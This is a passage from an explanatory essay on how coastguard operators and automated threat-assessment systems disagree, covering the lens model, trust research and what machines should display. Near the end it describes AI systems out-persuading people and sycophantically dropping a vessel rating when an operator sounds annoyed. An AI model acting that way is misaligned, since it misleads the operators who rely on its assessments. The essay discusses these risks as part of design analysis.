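Thresholds and definitions seldom change during a watch, so an organisation can compare the operator's with the machine's in advance. Its operators then need to check only data, cue weights and stories while the vessel is moving.

### The lens model

Psychologists use the lens model, which Egon Brunswik developed in the mid-twentieth century, to study how people weight cues. A person cannot see directly whether a vessel is hostile, so she infers it from cues. The model compares how strongly each cue is actually related to hostility with how much weight she gives it, which shows which cues she overrates or underrates.

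The Brunswik Society (2025) uses a 1955 study by Kenneth Hammond as an example. Ten clinical psychologists each estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between the estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

*Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* (Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, 2026) describes later uses that are closer to threat assessment. In one study, researchers modelled how people used cues such as range, speed and radar signature to decide whether aircraft on a radar screen were hostile. Others have applied the model to phishing emails and to nurses' judgements of which patients were at risk of a medical emergency.

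Researchers usually infer a judge's weights from her ratings, because people's own accounts of how they decide can be inaccurate. They show her many contacts with different combinations of cues and find the weighted sum that best reproduces her ratings. This takes a fair number of cases. Hammond had almost 20 patients for each cue. The cues also have to vary separately, because if every vessel with a silent transponder is moving fast, researchers can't tell which cue raised her rating.

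### The equation, term by term

A low correlation with the truth doesn't reveal what a judge is doing wrong. The lens model equation, which Ledyard Tucker put into its usual form in 1964, splits it into parts:

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

| Term | Meaning | A low value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| r (achievement) | The correlation between the judge's ratings and the truth | Poor ratings, for a reason still to be found |
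| Rₑ (predictability) | How well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth | The cues do not contain enough information |
| Rₛ (consistency) | How well a weighted sum of the cues reproduces the judge's own ratings | She rates similar contacts differently, or uses something outside the sum |
| G (matching) | The correlation between the predictions of those two weighted sums | Her cue weights are wrong |
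| C (unmodelled knowledge) | The correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained | She has no useful knowledge beyond the weighted sum |

Suppose an operator has a predictability of 0.9, a consistency of 0.8, a matching of 0.95 and no unmodelled knowledge. Her achievement is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.68. Perfect cue weights would raise it only to 0.72, while perfect consistency with the weights she already has would raise it to about 0.86. Teaching her more about smugglers would therefore help much less than getting her to rate the same kind of vessel the same way at the start and end of a shift.

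A program that applied her own weights without variation would also score 0.86. This is one reason Cognitive Shadow, the software planned for the vessel task, could sometimes do better than the person it imitates. But imitation loses any useful knowledge she has that the program does not capture.

The model's main weakness is that it normally assumes a weighted sum. A silent transponder might mean little on a fishing ground and a great deal beside an undersea cable, and a single weight can't express that difference. Yoon, He and Bolton argue in *A LAMSTAR Network-Based Human Judgment Analysis* that the assumption can misrepresent both the judge and the environment. They built a version that uses a neural network and tested it on data from an air traffic control task in which people predicted conflicts between aircraft.

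### Comparing two judges

The same equation can compare the operator with the machine instead of with the truth. If the machine's rating is itself a weighted sum of the cues, its consistency is 1 and the second half of the equation disappears:

agreement = G × operator's consistency

Here G measures how closely the operator's weighted sum matches the machine's. Suppose two operators' ratings each correlate 0.72 with the machine's. The first has a G of 0.96 and a consistency of 0.75, so she uses nearly the same weights as the machine but applies them unevenly. The second has a G of 0.75 and a consistency of 0.96, so he reliably weighs the evidence differently from the machine. Debating what a silent transponder means would be useful to him. It would be almost pointless for the first operator, who might need a clearer display or more rest.

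Bisantz and Pritchett (2003), in *Measuring the fit between human judgments and automated alerting algorithms*, reanalysed an earlier study of aircraft collision detection to compare people's judgements with those of algorithms that an automated alerting system might use. They used an n-system lens model, a version of the model with several judges who have separate cue weights but share the same cues and truth.

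Their analysis found the same main effects as the conventional statistics in the earlier study. It also showed more about which information people relied on, how the displays affected their judgements, and where people did and did not judge like the algorithms. Before choosing an algorithm, a designer could make this kind of comparison to find out where operators are likely to disagree with it. The algorithm that matches operators most closely may not be the best choice, since one that always gave the operator's own answer would add nothing.

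Telling operators how the machine weighs evidence can change how they handle a disagreement. In Bass's *Human-Automated Judge Learning*, giving some participants information about the automation's judgement strategy affected both how much they conflicted with the automation and how they compromised with it. Participants also learned from the automation over time, and those who were better judges were better at predicting its judgements.

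Correlations don't show whether one rater is consistently higher than the other, which is a common kind of disagreement. If an operator rates every vessel exactly 20 points above the machine, their ratings correlate perfectly, but the two will often give different labels. Analysts therefore also have to compare the average ratings. In 1990 Thomas Stewart combined the lens model equation with a skill measure from weather forecasting that also penalises ratings for being too high or too low overall.

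### A disagreement worked out cue by cue

For the vessel rated 50 and 85, suppose the operator and the machine have the same data, both start from a baseline of 20, and add or subtract points for three cues. The true weights in this invented example come from the coastguard's records of past contacts.

| | Operator | Machine | True weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Transponder is silent | +30 | +30 | +30 |
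| Vessel has changed course towards the harbour | +20 | +40 | +25 |
| Fishing gear is visible on deck | −20 | −5 | −20 |
| Rating | 50 | 85 | 55 |

The operator and the machine agree about the transponder. The course change accounts for 20 points of the 35-point gap and the fishing gear for the other 15. The operator slightly underrates the course change, while the machine greatly overrates it and underrates the gear.

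If the operator and machine split the difference, the rating is 67.5. This is 12.5 points too high, while the operator's own rating was only five points too low. Matthews and colleagues suggest averaging the two sets of cue weights as one possible compromise, but the resulting weights of 30, 30 and −12.5 give the same 67.5, because averaging each part of a sum also averages the total.

The average would have been more accurate than either rating if the true figure had been between about 59 and 76. Averaging works when the two judges err in opposite directions by similar amounts, which nobody can tell from the ratings alone. Looking up the cues gives a better answer. If the coastguard has reliable records only for fishing gear, correcting that weight lowers the machine's rating to 70 and leaves the operator's at 50. Their average is then 60, which is as far from the true figure as the operator's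 original rating. Correcting the course-change weight as well brings both ratings to 55.

The machine's weights are wrong here, perhaps because its developers used data from waters where smugglers carried nets as a disguise. If so, −5 may have been correct for those waters. A "true" weight holds only for a particular place and period, so an operator who knows where the machine's records came from can judge whether to expect the same mistake with the next trawler.

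When there isn't time to estimate weights from dozens of past ratings, the operator can have the machine rate a single contact again with one cue changed, if its software allows this, and estimate how much the same change would move her own rating. If removing the fishing gear raises the machine's rating by 5 points and would raise hers by 20, she has found part of the reason they disagree. Her estimate will be less reliable than one based on many ratings, because it depends on how well she knows her own habits.

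### Cues from a partner

An operator may also give the same cue a different weight depending on whether she saw it or heard about it from her partner. Matthews and colleagues tested this in a project for the US Air Force. Participants judged whether a person in a picture was a security threat. They could see some cues themselves, and received others in messages from a partner that described the results of sensor analysis, such as physiological signs of aggression that were invisible in the picture. The partner was either an AI called SentinelAI or a human called Morgan.

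The researchers had fixed the probability of a threat for every combination of cues, and participants first learned which cues were strong and which were weak. The researchers could therefore compare the weight participants gave each cue with the weight it deserved. Participants used cues fairly rationally, both when they could see them and when the partner reported them. But they gave some cues, including aggression, less weight when the partner reported them.

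In real operations, some discount would be reasonable. Suppose that 40% of hostile people and 10% of harmless people show signs of aggression. Seeing the signs directly multiplies the odds of a threat by 4. If a sensor detects aggression 80% of the time when it is present and falsely reports it 10% of the time when it is absent, it will report aggression in 38% of hostile people and 17% of harmless ones, so its report multiplies the odds by only about 2.2. The participants' discount was a mistake in the experiment because the researchers had set how strongly each cue indicated a threat. An operator who doesn't know how accurate a sensor is can't tell how large the discount should be.

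The discount may not have been specific to the AI's messages. *Expanding on the Impact of Humanness on One's Willingness to Trust* (Cumings, 2026), a dissertation by a member of the same group, reports what seems to be the same experiment. People with an AI partner made less use of all the information, including what they could see for themselves, than people with a human partner did. The effect was modest but statistically significant. The dissertation found no significant sign that they discounted the AI's messages in particular, but the test statistics suggest that about 74 people took part, so it could have missed a small discount.

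If the result holds, making the machine's messages more prominent would address the wrong problem. What would help is less clear, because the experiment does not show why people used their own observations less. They may have expected the AI to do more of the work, or found the task less engaging. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by measuring how long people looked at the visible cues.

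Matthews and colleagues expect people and machines to come closer to the truth as they learn about each other's strengths and biases. That seems plausible where operators later learn what the contacts were. Without this feedback, an operator can learn to predict the machine's ratings very well and still not know whether those ratings are right.

### Tools and teammates

Some disagreements continue after everyone has looked at the same cues and records. Matthews and colleagues propose that how an operator pictures the machine affects what kind of dispute follows.

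An operator who sees the machine as an instrument (the tool model) treats a conflicting rating as a technical problem about which method to use or how to weigh the cues. The way to settle it is to examine the evidence. She needs performance-based trust, which is confidence that the machine is reliable and competent.

An operator who pictures the machine as a partner with intentions (the teammate model) may still examine the evidence, but she also interprets the disagreement in terms of the team, asking whether the machine is trying to help, has a low opinion of her work, or is taking over a job that belongs to her. Settling such a dispute also requires relationship-based trust (a belief that the machine is sincere and well-intentioned) and a conversation in which each side considers the other's point of view.

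The theory takes its categories of dispute from research on human teams. Task conflict is about how best to do the work, while relationship conflict is personal animosity. Other disputes are about who should do which job and who outranks whom. In one example, a skilled professional resents a robot that assigns her to clean up after it. In another, analysts in a country hostile to the United States use an AI that concludes that American intentions are benign. They might see the AI as disloyal, although they could examine its conclusion like any other. The shorter *A New Theory of Robot Conflict and Compromise*, by largely the same group, similarly separates disputes about analysing a problem from disputes about dividing responsibilities.

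A humanlike voice or appearance encourages people to see a machine as a teammate, while numerical displays encourage them to see it as a tool. People also differ in how readily they treat machines as human, and the same person can switch between the two views during a conversation. Either view can cause problems. An operator who sees a conversational AI as a tool may not ask it useful questions, while one who sees it as a teammate may believe it wants to dominate her, or may like it so much that she stops checking what it says.

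### What the theory has evidence for

Parts of the theory rest on earlier research. One questionnaire described 20 military and security scenarios in which a robot judged a possible threat. In half, the robot used physical measurements, such as chemical traces, and in the other half it judged psychological qualities, such as an aggressive posture. Respondents' trust in the two kinds of judgement was related but distinct. In a later study, people's trust in the robot in the psychological scenarios predicted their trust in a security robot better when that robot judged psychology than when it used physical measurements. This suggests that an operator may trust a robot to detect explosives but not to recognise anger.

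Status also seems to matter. Matthews and colleagues cite an air traffic control simulation in which people accepted more recommendations from artificial agents that were more humanlike and held a lower rank. They also cite an analysis of over 200,000 conversations with language models, in which people tended to shift from language suited to a machine towards language suited to a person.

Cumings asked people to judge mistakes at a company that either a human or an AI partner might have caused. In preliminary results, they rated the AI's mistake as more serious in only two of ten scenarios, but wanted harsher consequences for the AI in eight and were less willing to work with it in all ten. This could reflect a bias against artificial partners. However, people may also find it easier to recommend switching off or replacing an AI than dismissing a colleague, and a software fault may recur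 in every copy.

None of this shows that the teammate model itself causes personal disputes. Matthews and colleagues call their theory preliminary and say that evidence is lacking on how an operator's picture of the machine shapes her reasoning and the resulting conflict. They are more confident about the tool model, which mostly extends existing research on automation. They also accept that cause and effect could be reversed, with a storylike conversation making the machine seem human. In one of their experiments, dialogue with a robot made people less willing to compromise. This fits the theory, but they had predicted the opposite and explained the result afterwards.

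The theory will be hard to test because people have limited awareness of how they picture a machine, and no standard questionnaire separates the two kinds of trust. The theory also allows many exceptions. People can take a technical dispute personally or discuss a story dispassionately, and one kind of conflict can turn into the other. Unless researchers say in advance which of these they expect, nearly any result would fit the theory.

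### The case for keeping machines as tools

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects the teammate as the usual model for designing machines. According to Matthews and colleagues, he distinguishes the goal of imitating people from that of building useful applications. He thinks the tool metaphor is often better for applications that must remain under human control. More broadly, he argues that machines have different abilities from people and cannot bear responsibility, and that designers lose sight of this when they model a machine on a colleague.

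His argument fits threat assessment well. An operator can discard a radar reading without worrying about being judged or giving offense. The design also keeps attention on questions that can be settled with records and sensors. Holbrook's experiments give little reason to fear that people would ignore a machine without humanlike features, since participants reversed their answers almost as often for a box with a text window as for an animated humanoid.

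The counterargument is that some tasks need more than a reading from the machine. An analyst working out why a ship has left its usual route may want to question the machine, hear its alternative explanations and tell it what she knows. Matthews and colleagues think humanlike design can help with this kind of complex, uncertain work. But a machine can answer questions in plain language and still present itself as software, without claiming friendship or feelings.

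Matthews and colleagues advise designers to choose early between the tool and teammate models and to keep the machine's features, training and instructions consistent with that choice. They do not yet recommend a particular level of humanlikeness. For a machine that only rates contacts, the tool model is the safer choice on current evidence, because the benefits of a teammate are still uncertain and a tool can avoid disputes about motives.

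### When two stories compete

Some threat assessments depend on a story about what somebody is doing and why. Matthews and colleagues contrast assessing a suspicious email with holding a parole hearing. One can score the email by counting features such as a false sender address. The parole board may imagine the prisoner living with a supportive family and finding work, or spending time with drug dealers he met in prison and returning to crime. Each story connects known facts through causes and intentions.

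Suppose a boat has been lying without lights near a harbour for an hour. The operator thinks its engine has failed. The machine partner, a system built on a language model, proposes that the crew is waiting to collect smuggled goods. These explanations have no sensible midpoint. The operator can give each a probability, but she needs evidence to decide which is more likely.

The operator should first check whether the machine produces a story that explains the cues. An ordinary classifier only computes a score from them. If she reads "smuggler" into a rating of 85, she has supplied the story herself, and comparing how she and the machine weight the cues will be more useful than debating the crew's intentions.

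Intelligence analysts have developed methods for testing stories against each other. Matthews and colleagues mention two, devil's advocacy and Team A/Team B analysis, from a 2009 US government handbook.

Devil's advocacy is for a group that already agrees. One person builds the strongest possible case against the accepted view:

1. She writes down the main conclusion, the assumptions behind it and the evidence for it.
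2. She picks the assumptions that look weakest, including any that nobody has stated.
3. She checks whether the evidence is reliable, whether important information is missing and whether someone could be deceiving the group.
4. She presents the best alternative explanation, and the group decides whether its conclusion still stands.

On the Vincennes, a devil's advocate might have asked what the crew would expect to see if the aircraft were an airliner. They would expect it to be climbing, and the ship's data showed that it was. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody had the job of pursuing the suggestion.

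In 2001 experiments, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people who really disagreed stimulated better thinking than people assigned to play devil's advocate. Colleagues can dismiss a critic who is only doing what she was told. A machine that disagrees on the basis of the evidence may therefore be more useful than one programmed to object to everything, provided the crew knows which kind it has.

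Team A/Team B analysis suits cases where people already hold two strong, opposing views. Each team builds the best case for one view, setting out the assumptions, main evidence and reasoning that connects them. Each also identifies missing information that could change its mind. The teams then present their cases and rebut each other before independent colleagues, who judge the arguments and may ask for more research. In a human-machine team, one analyst could argue for the machine's assessment and another for the operator's. The judges should see the evidence as well as the arguments, because a language model can write a fluent case for either side.

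The method does not guarantee a good answer. In 1976 the CIA let a "Team B" of outside experts challenge its estimates of Soviet military strength. The experts found no evidence that the Soviet Union had deployed a new kind of system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, but suggested that it might have done so secretly. Choosing members already suspicious of Soviet intentions made this reasoning more likely. A view is very hard to disprove if its supporters can explain missing evidence as secrecy, so each team should have to say beforehand what would count against its view.

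Both methods can take hours or days. An operator with ten minutes can still use their central idea, which is to look for an observation that the two stories predict differently. The boat has lain still for an hour, but this is poor evidence because a broken engine and a planned meeting would both explain it. Calling the crew on the radio is a better test. Suppose 80% of crews with engine trouble would answer, but only 20% of smugglers would. If the operator considers the stories equally likely beforehand, an answer lowers the probability of smuggling to 20%, and silence raises it to 80%.

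## What the machine should say when it disagrees

An operator can trace a disagreement to old data or a wrong cue weight only if the machine shows her more than its rating. Designers can add a confidence figure, the machine's record with similar contacts, a list of the evidence it used, an explanation in sentences, or a dialogue. All of these take time to read or hear. Some also make people agree with the machine more often without making them better at telling its correct ratings from its wrong ones.

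The earlier example of a hundred disagreements can separate these two effects. The machine was right in 60 of them and the operator in 40. Suppose designers replace the bare rating with one of two invented messages:

| | Good advice followed | Bad advice resisted | Switch rate | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare rating | 48 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 76% | 60 |
| Message A | 54 of 60 | 6 of 40 | 88% | 60 |
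| Message B | 54 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 70% | 78 |

Message A would look better in a study that measured only trust or agreement, but it doesn't improve accuracy. With message B, the operator agrees with the machine less often than she does with the bare rating, but she gets 18 more vessels right. Much of the research on what robots should tell people measures trust, so it often can't distinguish messages like A from messages like B.

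### Ratings and confidence figures

A bare rating is quick to read, but it looks the same whether the machine has strong evidence or almost none. The label can also mislead. In the coastguard example, a vessel that the machine labelled a threat had a 32% chance of being hostile. An operator who sees only the word "threat" may think an attack is likely. Showing the probability next to the alarm threshold would prevent this.

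A confidence figure helps the operator choose between her own judgement and the machine's if it is usually higher when the machine is right. Suppose that in 100 disagreements the machine is confident about 50 of its ratings and gets 45 of them right. It is unsure about the other 50 and gets 15 right, while she is right about the remaining 35. If she follows the confident ratings and otherwise keeps her own judgement, she gets 80 right (45 + 35). If the machine shows 90% beside every rating, the figure doesn't help her decide which ratings to follow.

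Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020) found that showing a model's confidence helped people calibrate their trust in it but didn't make their decisions more accurate. They suggest that people may also need information the model lacks. If the operator finds the same vessels hard to classify as the machine does, replacing its low-confidence ratings with her own judgement is unlikely to improve accuracy.

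The figure can also change how sure she feels. In a 2025 experiment by Jingshu Li and colleagues, people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's confidence, and this could persist after the AI was no longer involved. The effect was weaker when people learned immediately whether each decision was correct. Coastguards seldom get feedback that fast, so an operator who works with a machine that reports high confidence may gradually become overconfident.

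### The machine's record with similar contacts

An operator can't judge from a machine's overall accuracy whether to follow it in a particular case. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) had thirty instructor pilots fly simulated approaches with a decision aid that detected ice on the aircraft and advised them how to respond. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability. The others saw its confidence, continually updated, and had fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. The groups were small, but this is stronger evidence than a trust questionnaire because the participants were professionals and the researchers counted stalls.

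The machine's record in past disagreements matters most. Suppose the machine is right about 95% of vessels in clear weather and 70% in haze, while the operator is right about 80% in both. If their errors are independent, and each is as accurate with hostile vessels as with harmless ones, the machine is right in 83% of their disagreements in clear weather and only 37% in haze. A display showing "70% reliable" in haze would be accurate, but many operators would take it as a reason to defer to the machine, even though they would be right in most of these disagreements.

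Cognitive Shadow, the software planned for the vessel task, is an attempt to estimate reliability by situation. Alongside the model that imitates a person's decisions, it has what Schulze and colleagues call a "meta-model", which learns when the first model tends to fail. In outline, it works like this:

1. The first model rates contacts whose correct classification is known.
2. The software compares each rating with the correct one and records the features of the situation.
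3. The meta-model looks for patterns in the errors. It might find, for example, that the first model often misjudges vessels with a working transponder and a suspicious intelligence report.
4. When a new contact appears, the meta-model uses those patterns to estimate how reliable the first model's recommendation is, and the operator can use the estimate to decide whether to rely on it.

This can work only if the errors follow a pattern and the meta-model has enough errors to find it. Each participant in the vessel study classified 90 vessels in the three main scenarios and got about 17 wrong. A model that imitated one participant and erred as often would provide very few errors for any one type of situation.

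The meaning of the estimate also depends on what counts as correct in the first step. The vessel task has a fixed rule, so the researchers know the right answer. At sea, the easiest standard to record would be whether the operator accepted the recommendation. A meta-model trained on that would predict agreement, so 90% would mean only that the operator would normally agree, which doesn't help when she has just disagreed. Cognitive Shadow also adjusts its recommendations to immediate feedback from users, so operators could train it to repeat their mistakes.

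Schulze and colleagues have not yet tested whether the reliability estimate helps anyone, and a separate paper on the meta-models was still under review.

A test must also consider how well operators know their own reliability, because a reliability figure for the machine is useful mainly when operators can compare it with their own. After each main scenario, participants answered true-or-false questions about what had been happening. They got 59 to 67% right, when guessing would give 50%, and they tended to be overconfident in their answers in every scenario.

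### Listing the evidence

If the machine lists the evidence behind a rating, an operator can see when she is about to count something twice. To the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado, the silent transponder seemed to confirm the missile symbol, but the system had already used that silence to choose the symbol. A short line under the symbol could have shown this, and the crew could have read it in the minute they had.

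In some of the early experiments on this, Ning Wang, David Pynadath and Susan Hill (2016) had people work with a simulated robot that scouted buildings and reported whether they were safe to enter. The person then decided whether to take the time to put on protective gear. Some versions of the robot added an explanation, which could give the robot's confidence or describe what its sensors had detected. The software generated these explanations automatically from the model the robot used to make decisions.

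The explanations improved trust and the team's performance, though the results varied with their content. A sensor-by-sensor report can expose a faulty part, which a single confidence figure can't. If the robot reports that its camera detects no gunmen, and gunmen then turn up in two buildings, the person can stop relying on the camera and still trust the chemical sensor.

### X-rays and angry voices

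Jinchao Lin and colleagues (2022) tested whether the kind of evidence a robot reports affects how much people trust it. The 118 participants, all students at an American university, each played a soldier who travelled through a town ahead of a motorcade and stopped at 24 places to look for threats. After the participant had looked at a scene for about 20 seconds, an unseen robot sent a text message that called the scene safe or threatening and gave a reason. Half the participants always received reasons based on physical measurements, such as a weapon-shaped object in an X-ray image. The others received psychological reasons, such as agitated speech or tense body posture.

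The researchers also varied how dangerous the scenes looked. Calm scenes had new buildings and one suspicious object, while the most dangerous had boarded windows, fire or smoke, and people who seemed ready to riot. The robot labeled seven of the eight calmest scenes safe and seven of the eight most dangerous ones threatening. Of the eight in between, it labeled four safe and four threatening.

Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were in the robot's assessment and how likely they were to act on its recommendation. These trust ratings averaged about 4 when the robot's verdict matched the visible danger and about 2.5 when it didn't. The kind of reason the robot gave made no significant difference overall. People trusted the physical reason more when the robot reported a threat in a calm scene, but only one scene tested this. It showed people standing near a bus stop, and the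 robot cited either an X-ray image of a weapon or an agitated voice that the participant couldn't hear. The result may depend on the details of those two messages.

Lin and colleagues consider the participants fairly rational because they combined the robot's verdict with what they could see. That is the right general approach, but the study can't show whether they gave the verdict the right weight. If one calm scene in 20 contains a threat, an X-ray alarm with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises the probability to 32%, and one with a ratio of 50 raises it to 72%. Participants had no such figures, and nobody told them whether the robot was right.

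Trusting a machine mainly when it confirms what the operator sees also makes the machine less useful. An X-ray camera helps most when somebody in a quiet street has a hidden weapon, but participants tended to doubt the robot in such cases. Naming the sensor did not overcome that doubt. A message that also gave the sensor's false-alarm rate might, and it would give operators a sound reason to change their minds.

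### Who trusts which robot

Before the task, participants filled in several questionnaires. One was the Robot Threat Assessment scale, the set of 20 security scenarios mentioned earlier. For each scenario, respondents rate how far the robot is making a psychological judgement, how confident they are in its analysis and how likely they would be to act on its advice. Lin and colleagues correlated the questionnaire answers with trust during the task:

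| Attitude before the task | Trust when the robot gave physical reasons | Trust when it gave psychological reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in robots that judge psychology | −0.10 | 0.42 |
| Confidence in robots that take physical measurements | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Willingness to rely on a robot partner | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Dislike of interacting with robots | −0.21 | −0.38 |
| Belief that automation either works perfectly or is useless | −0.41 | −0.14 |

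In the first three rows, participants' general opinion of robots predicted their trust fairly well when the robot gave psychological reasons and hardly at all when it gave physical ones. The differences between the groups in the last two rows could be due to chance. Participants' anxiety and sense of threat did not explain the links between their attitudes and their trust.

Matthews and colleagues cite this study as evidence that people use separate tool and teammate models, but the second row fits that account poorly. The researchers expected confidence in robots that take physical measurements to matter most when the robot took them, as the account implies, but it predicted trust only in the other group. The two kinds of message also produced only slightly different impressions. Participants rated how psychological the robot's judgements were at an average of 3.2 out of 5 when it gave psychological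 reasons and 2.8 when it gave physical ones.

A simpler explanation is that people who can't judge the evidence fall back on their general opinion of robots. Most people have some idea of what an X-ray image can show, but few know how accurately a microphone can detect hostile intent. If this is right, operators who receive the same message about a suspect's voice will disagree about how much to trust it because they have different opinions of robots, whatever the message's accuracy. Such messages would need a published error rate more than most other messages do.

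Lin and colleagues suggest adapting messages to the person, for example by stressing the robot's fallibility to people inclined to see it as a teammate. They didn't test this. They also had no correct level of trust to compare people with, so their results can't show which people needed the warning.

### Explanations in full sentences

Language models have made it easy to attach a paragraph of reasons to any rating. In an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025), 308 participants used a language model to answer factual questions. Explanations increased their reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, much as message A does in the first table. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

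Longer explanations can also make people more confident in an answer, even when the extra length does not make it more accurate. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found this effect with language models, and found that people overestimated the models' accuracy when they read their ordinary explanations. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's actual confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

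Both studies used questions with known answers, and their participants were not under threat. The findings probably carry over to threat assessment, because an operator in a hurry has even less time to look for flaws in a fluent paragraph. Explanations were useful when they gave readers something to check or a genuine signal of doubt. For a vessel, a link to the radar recording or photograph serves the same purpose as a cited source. Contradictions can help in the same way, so designers should be wary of software that removes them before the operator sees them.

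In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) recommend transparency as a way to foster trust in human-robot teams. They also found that the outcome of a task affected trust equally at every level of transparency. This suggests that transparency raised trust without making it depend more closely on how well the robot did.

If one program computes the rating and a language model writes the explanation, the explanation may not name the cues that moved the rating. The program might rate a trawler as suspect because of its course, while the explanation cites its silent transponder. An operator who learns that the transponder is broken would then dismiss the rating, even though the trawler's course still supports it. Designers can check for this mismatch by changing the cue that the explanation names and seeing whether the rating changes.

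### A robot that explains itself and loses trust

In a later experiment, Matthews and colleagues paired people with a robot that disagreed with them in most scenes (*Compromise in human-robot collaboration for threat assessment*, first published in 2024). Participants again judged simulated urban scenes from several cues, and the robot gave its own assessment before they made their final one.

In the experimental conditions, participants could open a scripted dialogue in which the robot justified its view. One condition added "inner speech", in which participants also heard the robot reason towards its assessment as though thinking aloud. The control conditions used a single explanatory message and a statement that the robot meant well.

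Dialogue and inner speech both reduced trust and willingness to compromise, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Cumings, one of the team, gives effect sizes for what appears to be the same experiment. Inner speech lowered trust, with two partial eta squared values of 0.178 and 0.145. Partial eta squared is roughly the share of the variation in trust associated with the robot's inner speech, after setting aside variation due to other factors in the experiment. By convention, anything above 0.14 is a large effect.

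Matthews and colleagues think that speech led people to see the robot as a teammate that kept obstructing them. People in the control conditions would have seen it as a tool, and could accept that a tool makes mistakes in a confusing environment. On this account, the speech weakened people's belief in the robot's good intentions more than it strengthened their belief in its competence.

Other research gives this some support. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* describes an experiment that tracked people's brain activity, hormones, opinions and behaviour as they dealt with a robot, and found that the more engaging robot had more to lose. Researchers writing on Robohub say that expressive behaviour makes a robot's mistake seem less like a malfunction and more like a social violation. But an obvious mistake lets a robot's partner down in a way that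 a difference of opinion does not.

Matthews and colleagues cite other studies in which inner speech made a physical robot seem more alive and intelligent, and helped people learn in medical training. Those robots mostly cooperated with people. The difference fits the idea that speech makes a friendly robot seem friendlier and a contrary one more annoying, but it doesn't show that speech from either kind of robot improves judgement. Holbrook's participants who thought the robot more intelligent gave way to it more often, although its advice was random.

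### Other ways to explain the result

The robot may simply have seemed inaccurate. If the only choices are "threat" and "safe", one side is wrong in every disagreement. Someone who disagrees with the robot in more than half of the scenes, and believes she is right about 80% of all scenes, must conclude that the robot is wrong about at least 30%. Every participant had this reason for doubt, but dialogue may have drawn more attention to it by restating each disagreement.

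The scripted reasons may also have been weak. If an operator asks why a quiet street is dangerous, gets a poor answer and then trusts the robot less, the dialogue has worked as it should. Matthews and colleagues' 2026 account doesn't report whether the final assessments became less accurate, so we can't tell whether the dialogue did any harm. Inner speech could also have lowered trust by letting people hear the robot hesitate.

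The comparison could also be misleading because a statement of good intent can itself improve collaboration. Matthews and colleagues say it did for fighter pilots in a simulated mission with an automated teammate. If the statement raised trust in the control conditions, dialogue would look harmful by comparison even if it had no effect.

Cumings suggests that the lost trust may partly come from a bias against AI, which also showed in people's wish for harsher consequences when an AI makes a mistake. But participants in the control conditions also worked with a robot, so a general bias would have affected them too. It could explain the difference between conditions only if speech made the bias stronger, which is close to the researchers' original explanation.

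New experiments could separate these possibilities:

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| People saw the robot as an uncooperative teammate | The same words do no harm as an impersonal text display |
| Dialogue drew attention to how often the robot disagreed | Dialogue does no harm when the robot disagrees rarely |
| The robot's reasons were weak | Trust falls after weak reasons and rises after strong ones |
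| The statement of good intent raised trust in the controls | The difference disappears when the controls don't include the statement |

The researchers would also need to find out whether dialogue made people reject good advice, bad advice or both. Until someone does, the experiment is a reason not to assume that conversation helps, but it doesn't show that conversation makes threat assessment worse.

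### Winning an argument it should lose

Dialogue could also fail in the opposite direction if a capable language model talks an operator out of a correct judgement. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Operators are not trained debaters, and they also have to watch a screen while answering a machine that can produce a new argument in seconds.

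In the coastguard example, the machine was right in 38% of disagreements. If it persuaded the operator 90% of the time, whether or not it was right, she would be correct in about 40 of every 100 disagreements (34 in which she rightly gave way and 6 in which she rightly held out). She would be correct in 62 if she ignored the machine. If the machine were right in 95% of disagreements, its persuasiveness would do far more good than harm, but the argument would be unnecessary because she could simply follow its ratings.

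A dispute over a vessel differs from an appeal for money because an operator can often check a claim about a radar track. Persuasive skill may also matter less when she has strong evidence of her own. The risk is greatest for claims she can't check in time, such as what the crew intends. Matthews and colleagues' robot followed a script and lost trust, but a modern language model can adapt its arguments to the person. Designers therefore can't assume from the 2024 result that operators will resist being persuaded.

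A language model can also give way too easily. Matthews and colleagues list sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, among the ways AI systems can mislead. If the machine drops its rating from 85 to 50 because the operator sounded annoyed, she will think it has confirmed her view. A simple safeguard is to let only new evidence about the contact change the rating, not repeated arguments from either side, and to show her which item changed it.

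### What to put on the screen

The best-supported choice for a coastguard operator is a short message that gives a probability, the machine's record in similar conditions, and the evidence it did and did not use. In haze, which tripled the machine's false-alarm rate in the earlier example, the message might read: "Possible threat, 14%. In haze, 8 of the last 60 alarms were real. Used: radar from 40 seconds ago, silent transponder. Not used: radio." Within a few seconds, she can see that most alarms in haze are false, that the 14% already takes the silent transponder into account, so she shouldn't count it again, and that what she has just heard from the captain by radio is new evidence.

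A count of past alarms is better than a percentage alone because it shows how few cases the record contains. If 8 of 60 alarms were real threats, the long-run share of real threats could plausibly be from about 7% to 24%.

The machine can leave longer explanations until she asks for them. The most useful questions have answers she can check, such as how old the photograph is or how the rating would change without the fishing gear. The machine could also show the strongest evidence against its rating, which would give her a reason to overrule it when it is wrong. No study described here has tested that idea on threat assessments.

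None of them has tested the whole message either. An organisation that tests its crews with recordings of past contacts could give some operators the bare rating and others the longer message. It should also time them, because a message that improves judgement but takes thirty seconds to absorb may be worse than a bare rating when a crew has only a minute to decide.

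## Who judges first, who decides, and what happens when they cannot agree

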